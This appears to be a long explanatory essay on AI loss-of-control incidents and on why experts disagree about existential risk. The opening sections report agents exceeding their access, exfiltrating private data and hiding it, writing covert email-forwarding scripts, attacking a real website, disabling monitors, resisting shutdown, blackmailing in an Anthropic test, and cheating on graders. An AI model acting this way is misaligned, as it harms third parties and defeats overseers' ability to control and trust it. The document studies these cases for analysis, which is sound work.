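In October, OpenAI also published four cases from June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) says that the company found three of them only in August or September, and that its public list had grown to 19 incidents. In one of the June cases, an agent looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system and changed it. The agent kept its access even after the changes were undone. It downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and didn't tell its evaluators what it had done. In another, an agent found a way to reach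 the internet, although it knew it wasn't allowed to, and kept improving its method after finishing the task.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, but it isn't sure.

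An experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs also went wrong in October. The company asked agents for the official answers to mathematical problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents started probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the real set of problems. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account based on other reports, says the agents impersonated Epoch's staff and made more than 200 attempts to reach its private test records within three hours. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the difference and went back to the real one.

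Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. The experiment suggests that persistence can turn into hacking when a task is impossible. Because the instructions demanded extreme persistence, the experiment can't show how often agents would resort to hacking after a normal request.

### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit in California, gave AI models simple math problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. It ran the test with and without an instruction to allow the shutdown, which helps show what effect the instruction had. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 7 of 100 runs when it was told to allow the shutdown, and much more often when it wasn't.

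Two researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models might simply be confused, since they had been instructed both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that accepting the shutdown mattered more, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later found that some models, including xAI's Grok 4, still sometimes interfered even when instructed not to. So confusion explains some of the resistance but probably not all of it, and a model can resist shutdown without fearing death, as Russell's coffee robot does.

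In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on a more dramatic kind of resistance, in which 16 models from several companies were put in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one version, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often it would blackmail someone in a real office.

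They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was in a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting for the researchers. It is also evidence that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to let AI systems earn trust.

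### The International AI Safety Report's verdict

In February 2026, months before the summer's incidents, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at levels that could enable one. Inside Privacy, a law firm's website, summarises the main abilities as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown.

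The July agents made considerable progress on two of these. They worked around OpenAI's controls for days, and they divided up a complicated project and handed off their work when their runs were about to end. But their long-term plan depended on a mistaken belief about the scorer, which one test submission might have exposed. They also had no effective response when a large share of them stopped running. The October agents that switched off alerts and removed a monitor came closer to undermining human control, though no one has shown that they were preparing for anything.

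The Singapore Consensus, published in August, also says that current AI abilities are insufficient for a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe the existing results as evidence about separate abilities, not evidence that any system could combine them. But they cite the February report for their overall verdict, so theirs isn't a second assessment that accounts for developments over the summer. The verdict still seems right, though current abilities are closer to sufficient than they were in February.

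### Early misalignment or bad security?

Stuart Russell thinks significant losses of control are already happening. He told a conference in India in November that OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. Whether he is right depends partly on how loss of control is defined. A United Nations scientific panel describes it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which was arguably true at OpenAI for several days. The attack probably doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, because OpenAI regained control.

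People who share Russell's worry can point out that the agents behaved much as instrumental convergence predicts. Their goal was only to get a passing score, but they collected credentials and access because these might help. Some joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to find something useful, though they couldn't explain how the attack would help.

Yoshua Bengio has suggested how training could have produced this behaviour. In an essay of 11 September, quoted by Financiarul, he argued that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating. If a grading program fails to detect cheating, the agent still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. In one of the June cases, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data about hospital beds. A separate AI model that graded its answers didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access.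 This supports Bengio's explanation but doesn't prove that the same thing caused the July attack.

Others see mainly a failure of security. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the intruding agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that security experts drew a similar lesson. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, which suggests that ordinary precautions can work when companies use them.

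The security explanation fits Anthropic's incidents best, because the company had given its models false information about where they were. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and many wrote that they were going beyond their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Better isolation could have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have stopped them from looking for ways to cheat.

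The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The comparison is useful because the genie doesn't need plans of its own. But it isn't very reassuring, since people who fear a takeover have long worried about an AI that pursues an assigned goal too single-mindedly.

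But cheating on a test is very different from taking power. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test might have no goals beyond that test. The agents that ended their own runs to help others weren't trying to survive above all else, though some of them believed they could no longer pass, so they may have thought they had little to lose. People also stopped some of the worst attempts with fairly ordinary precautions, although AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone being alert.

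If agents stay within their limits whenever a task is possible and the limits are clear, companies can prevent most incidents by designing tasks better. AISI's results are some evidence that they don't, because some of its agents misbehaved when they could have solved the task properly. An experiment that varied only how clear the limits were would be more convincing evidence of which explanation is better than another accidental breach.

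Knowing what agents do with access they no longer need would also help. An agent pursuing only its task has no reason to keep that access once the task is over. The June agent kept improving its route to the internet after finishing its task. Its behavior is therefore more troubling than that of the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face for clues about a score, but it is only one case. If agents repeatedly saved access for later, or copied themselves to computers outside their developers' control, poor security alone would be a much weaker explanation.

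Deceiving operators would matter more than deceiving a scoring program, because people rely on honest records to notice problems. Astra's false denial would be strong evidence of misalignment if investigators found that Astra had removed the monitor to avoid oversight. If it had copied the code carelessly and then described its work incorrectly, the case would be closer to an ordinary software error.

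Bengio's explanation suggests a further test, in which developers would train a model with graders that reliably catch cheating, then put it in unfamiliar situations where it could cheat without any grader noticing. If it stayed honest there, the summer's behaviour would look like a fixable fault in training. If it cheated only when it expected nobody to check, the training would have taught it to hide its cheating. Wijk and his co-authors didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data.

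## How many experts expect a catastrophe, and why do they not converge?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think AI probably won't cause an existential catastrophe, but they don't think the chance is tiny. In a survey published in September 2026, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. People with a record of accurate forecasting usually give lower figures, and estimates from well-known individuals range from below 1 percent to 99 percent. The large surveys all finished before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so their results can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

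### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Each participant answered one of three versions of a question about extinction. The plainest version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 people answered that version, and their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent.

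Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5 percent. The median rose to 10 percent in the third version, which asked about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Yet failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it should be less likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The third version may have drawn higher answers because it described a specific way for things to go wrong, which made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

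The median had hardly moved before then. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median probability of 5 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although another research group got 2 percent with a similar question.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the plainest version of the question was now 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across all three versions of the question, 26 percent of researchers put the chance at 25 percent or higher.

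The same researchers worried more about other risks. Asked about the next 30 years, 83 percent thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent of whom named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, since someone can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry mostly about deepfakes, which already exist.

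The experts also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which speed would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster than now, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current speed.

### What forecasters answer

Publishing papers about AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, therefore compares specialists with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. In 2022 it held a tournament in which both groups estimated the chances of several disasters, debated their estimates in teams and then revised them.

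The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median AI specialist gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause one by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.1 percent. The specialists' median estimate for human extinction caused by AI was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 percent.

The Institute asked nearly the same question about catastrophe in May and June 2026. This time it used its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of specialists and superforecasters who answer new questions every few weeks or months. The overall medians appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg column:

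| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI authors | Extinction or similar loss of power, at any time | 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI authors (1,580 in the whole survey) | The same | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | 2.1% |
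| Panel, May–June 2026 | AI specialists | The same | 5% |
| Panel, May–June 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2.4% |

The specialists' median fell from 12 to 5 percent, but that doesn't mean specialists became less worried, because the Institute recruited different people for the two surveys. Many specialists in the tournament already worked on existential risk, and about half of the specialists who started it dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The 2026 panel draws on a wider range of experts, including economists. The superforecasters barely changed their answer, even though AI improved greatly between the two surveys.

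The panel also estimated the risk for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. Experts therefore disagree about risk partly because they disagree about how good AI will be in a few years.

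None of these surveys measures the chance of a takeover. The Institute's definition includes mass deaths from a terrorist's AI-designed pathogen but leaves out a peaceful, permanent loss of human power, which AI Impacts counts.

### How much the wording matters

The mean in AI Impacts' surveys is much higher than the median because a few people give very high answers. If nine researchers say 5 percent and a tenth says 95 percent, the median is 5 percent but the mean is 14 percent. The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean is also valid because it gives some weight to the most worried researchers, who may know something the others don't.

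The change between 2023 and 2024 also looks larger or smaller depending on whether one uses the median or the mean. The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose by only about two points. People like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5 or exactly 10 percent, and the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of answers changes. In 2024, only 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, so the median only just reached 10 percent, and it would be misleading to say that researchers had become twice as worried.

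AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to critics of the project's method by pointing out that researchers gave similar answers to four differently worded questions about extremely bad outcomes. That's good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one question. But all four questions asked for a percentage, and that format may affect the answers a lot. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in percentages, their median answer was a few percent. When it gave them examples of rare events and asked for odds such as "1 in 10,000", the median fell below one in a million. Experts are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but it may not be zero.

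Predictions about dates are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but an even chance only by 2098 that machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, yet they are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey. If phrasing can shift a date that much, it would be rash to rely on the difference between a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction.

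Even survey organisers can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 percent, which the Institute's report presented as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. The Institute changed the report after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

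The definition of a catastrophe makes an even bigger difference. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These experts could count a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by the same year at only 0.3 percent, but the Institute's definition required more than 800 million deaths.

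### Who answers

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take part in a survey in 2024, and only about 10 percent replied. About 760 people said the chance of an existential catastrophe was at least 10 percent. We don't know what most of the people who didn't reply think. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer questions about its future than people who find the subject silly. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but it couldn't compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

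The sample also underrepresents people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants. Their employees know more about the newest models, but they also have more money at stake.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers at Harvard asked the audience of a public event about AI risk almost the same question as AI Impacts, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The audience answered before the event began, so the speakers had not influenced them. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most.

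Expert panels can also have selection bias. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 269 of the 272 experts in the MIT study had worked on AI risk for at least two years. This makes them well informed, but few people spend years on a danger they consider imaginary. A survey of people who have studied the question will probably overrepresent those who believe the danger is real, while a survey of everyone in AI will include many people who have hardly thought about it.

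### Individual estimates

Newspapers often quote estimates by famous researchers as if they were answers to one question. These four show why that's misleading:

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
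| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | AI turns out to be catastrophic, no deadline |
| Yann LeCun | December 2023 | Below 1% | p(doom), not defined further |

Bengio gave his figure to the Australian broadcaster ABC. His warnings in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) include no new figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a social media post for LeCun's figure, and also cites an estimate of 99 percent by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

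Bengio's number is the highest of the four in the table, but he may not have been the most worried. A 10 percent chance within ten years is a much more immediate danger than a 20 percent chance with no deadline. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per decade, the cumulative risk would reach 52 percent after seven decades. Bengio's "catastrophic" could also include outcomes that people survive, which Hinton and Hubinger excluded.

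Hinton was less definite than the table suggests. When a BBC interviewer put the figure to him, he agreed it was "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. In 2024 he said his own estimate was above 50 percent, but he gave 10 to 20 percent in public because many people he respected were less worried. His public estimate was therefore partly based on other people's estimates, so counting it as a separate opinion counts theirs twice.

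Hubinger's estimate concerns future AI. He said "the risk from present models is low", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Some headlines about his estimate, including Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, omit this distinction between present and future AI.

Even one person's estimates can differ widely depending on what they mean by doom. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 46 percent chance that people would somehow have ruined their future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. A journalist could have honestly reported either number as his p(doom). In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's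 human extinction warning*). This warning can't be compared with either figure, though it sounds worse.

### The Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, along with hundreds of other researchers and public figures, but LeCun did not.

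The statement shows that concern about extinction extends beyond a few outsiders. The heads of three leading AI companies said publicly that their own products might eventually contribute to human extinction, which is unusual for any industry.

The one-sentence statement doesn't show how likely its signatories thought extinction was. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent could sign it for the same reason that people support preparations for a nuclear war they don't expect. It also doesn't mention a takeover, a deadline or a policy. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign. Altman, who was racing to build more powerful AI, could sign it alongside Bengio, who had just called for a pause.

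We also can't tell from the number of signatures what share of experts agree, because nobody counted the people who read the statement and declined to sign. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that its contributors agree on the core findings, for example that AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated, but differ on how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate.

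### Tool or agent?

The researcher Severin Field tried to find out which beliefs lie behind these differences by surveying 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent on AI safety. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

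Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AI won't have its own goals, that people can always turn it off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. This closely resembles the disagreement between Gilder, who compares AI to an abacus, and the researchers who worry about instrumental convergence. These are only tendencies, and many people held a mixture of views.

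Most participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78 percent in Field's summary, 77 percent in his table). But 43 percent said that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These participants may think that catastrophic risks deserve attention from specialists but get too much coverage in newspapers.

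Field also found that many participants didn't know the main ideas of AI safety research. Only 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Participants who knew AI safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. For example, 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

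Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That's possible, but we can't tell from his data whether the knowledge or the worry came first, and people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety. His sample also includes about ten safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, and they could account for part of the pattern. The link is also fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

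In a small experiment, Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and then asked for their opinions again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A short text can't replace proper study of the subject, and only 87 people reached this stage. Still, if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, an excerpt by Stuart Russell might have had more effect. The most worried participants, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

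### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether much longer discussion would narrow the disagreement. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes how the participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing with one another online and in video calls.

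| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start of the project and about 170 times as high at the end. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

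The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed surprisingly closely about the technology. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important intellectual work.

They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to far surpass people at everything, including physical work. They also thought AI systems would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction, that killing everyone would stay difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger. These points resemble the steps in Carlsmith's calculation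 where small differences multiply into large ones.

When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a big fall in population or widespread misery, the medians were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Many of the sceptics thought serious trouble from AI was quite likely but would probably take centuries. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that many of them considered even their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

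The 2026 panel had a similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and the median expert said 62 percent. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters also expected progress on long software tasks to come two years sooner than the experts did. Yet they thought hundreds of millions of deaths were less likely than the experts did. Telling such people that AI is improving quickly won't change their minds about that risk, because they already think so.

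#### The questions that mattered most

The two groups also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates. The worried participants said they would relax somewhat if years passed without one.

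Even so, the Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The average is low partly because it includes the cases where nothing dangerous turns up, and those would change the estimates only a little.

The groups also wanted to know different things. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about whether alignment research would succeed, while the sceptics cared more about deadly technologies and AI systems that actually sought power. A major advance in alignment might therefore reassure the worried participants without affecting the sceptics, who never thought the problem was that serious. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, mattered little to either group.

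### Different starting assumptions

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived everything so far. The worried participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans got there. This is close to Musk's chimpanzee argument. Both groups were drawing on real history, and there's no agreed way to decide which history is the better guide to AI.

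People with different starting assumptions can stay far apart even if they interpret new evidence in the same way. Suppose one person thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent and another thinks it's 25 percent. Both then learn of a test result that they consider ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 1 percent and the worried person's to about 77 percent, so the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to 76. To reach even 25 percent, the sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

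The two sides would eventually agree if they had enough evidence, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so they can't check their forecasts against repeated outcomes as weather forecasters do every day. Without such outcomes, both sides have to judge how much they can learn about an unprecedented event from a near miss or a strange experiment.

The sceptics also thought that arguments about the future with many steps are usually wrong, while the worried participants gave them more weight. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference might come from the groups' positions rather than their temperaments. Someone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain why history won't repeat itself, while a sceptic can just point to history. This explanation seems right, but it doesn't make the long arguments more reliable.

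Superforecasters' past accuracy is a reason to take them seriously, but they showed it mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two. Their record on AI is weaker. In the 2022 tournament, both they and AI specialists underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. But predicting how well AI does mathematics isn't the same as predicting whether it kills people, and the Institute found no clear link between accuracy on the tournament's early questions and worry about extinction.

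Much of the uncertainty would remain even if experts converged. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts explained only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty explained the rest.

### Money

Each side accuses the other of letting financial interests shape its views. Like Musk, AI companies can gain from both alarm and reassurance. Alarm might bring regulations that small competitors can't afford to comply with, while reassurance might prevent regulation altogether. Organisations that study AI risk depend on donors who think the risk is serious. LeCun runs a company whose approach competes with language models, so he benefits when people believe language models are a dead end.

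Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced it. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade says the sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and many of them work on safety.

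Money can't explain most of the worry, though. The AI Impacts surveys, where half the respondents gave at least 10 percent, contain relatively few people from the leading companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the danger freely. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives express more fear in private than in public, which is the opposite of what you would expect if the fear were a sales technique. (He didn't name them, so nobody can check this.)

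Money can't explain most of the scepticism either. A superforecaster gets nothing from AI companies for putting the risk at 0.1 percent. Money probably influences what people say in public and which jobs they take more than what they privately believe. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may refuse to work at an AI company, or may join one to make it safer, so a company's staff can have unusual opinions even if their salaries haven't changed anyone's mind.

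Murphy and colleagues found that their panel mostly forecast much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who say superintelligence is imminent. The executives may be exaggerating, or they may have seen models the panel hasn't, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

### Friends and colleagues

The worried and sceptical participants in the Institute's 2023 project came from different social circles. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the worried specialists. Other worried participants came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Most of the sceptics came from the much smaller competitive forecasting community.

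One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That's partly sensible, because colleagues may have noticed something you missed. But if everyone waits for their peers to move first, a group can keep the same opinion long after the evidence has changed. This influence also means that a conclusion shared by 11 people who talk mostly to one another is weaker evidence than one that 11 strangers reached separately.

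People can also have something to lose by changing their minds. Another reader of the Institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers have more to lose than superforecasters, because they may be among the most important people in history if they're right. In this reader's view, a superforecaster who moved from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3 percent would lose hardly anything, so it's telling that the superforecasters didn't move. The argument has some force, but superforecasters may want to protect their reputation for not getting carried away.

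Social pressure may have changed since then, because fear of AI became much more respectable in the summer of 2026. There is little evidence from after the break-ins, and it is weak. In October the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another third found it somewhat plausible. But nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Cybernews had no earlier poll of the same people, so its results can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

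## Which is the worse mistake, careless development or dismissing the danger?

Careless development is the worse mistake, because it can cause a disaster whatever the developer believes. Dismissing the danger does harm mainly by making people careless, and someone who thinks a takeover is impossible may still test his models thoroughly, if only because customers don't want models that hack into other people's computers. OpenAI's leaders had warned about AI risk for years, but the company's agents still attacked Hugging Face.

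People could also make the opposite mistake and hold AI back because of a danger that doesn't exist. How much to spend on safety and whether to slow development depend on how the harm from each mistake compares.

### What each mistake would cost

If the danger is real and developers build without adequate safeguards, the worst result is an existential catastrophe, which nobody could reverse. If the danger isn't real, restraint could lead to many deaths by delaying medical advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If restrictions delayed a cure by one year, several million more people might die, and those deaths would also be irreversible.

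Restraint could also concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's later proposals would let big companies with armies of lawyers write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He added that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The first complaint has less force if the rules cover only the most powerful models, since a company that makes video tools wouldn't have to follow them. The second is harder to answer, because a government that can block any model can also decide who gets the best ones, which would help a president planning a coup.

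Talk of extinction may also distract from harms we can already observe, as *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues. Officials have limited time, and working on superintelligence leaves them less of it for deepfakes. But some precautions help with both present harms and a possible takeover. Software that catches an agent stealing passwords works the same way whether a criminal sent the agent or it acted unprompted.

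Governments can usually lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. That's a good reason to accept some needless caution, but it doesn't determine how much.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A simple rule is that a measure pays if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, *r* is the share of that probability the measure removes, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the measure. Suppose a measure removes 20 percent of the risk. At a probability of 1 percent, it is worth up to 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 percent of the loss.

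| Probability of catastrophe | Largest worthwhile cost, as a share of the loss | The same, if the loss equals 100 years of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | About a week of world output |
| 1% | 0.2% | About ten weeks |
| 15% | 3% | Three years |

The lowest probability is roughly the median sceptic's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, and the highest is the middle of Musk's range. The value of the loss in the last column is arbitrary, and anyone who cares about future generations will think it far too low.

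The world produces about $110 trillion of goods and services a year, so even the sceptic in the top row should be willing to spend about $2 trillion on this measure. Outside audits of every leading AI company might cost $10 billion a year, or $100 billion over ten years. Even if the audits removed only 1 percent of the risk instead of 20 percent, they would be worth up to $110 billion to the sceptic. All three people should therefore support them, although their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 150.

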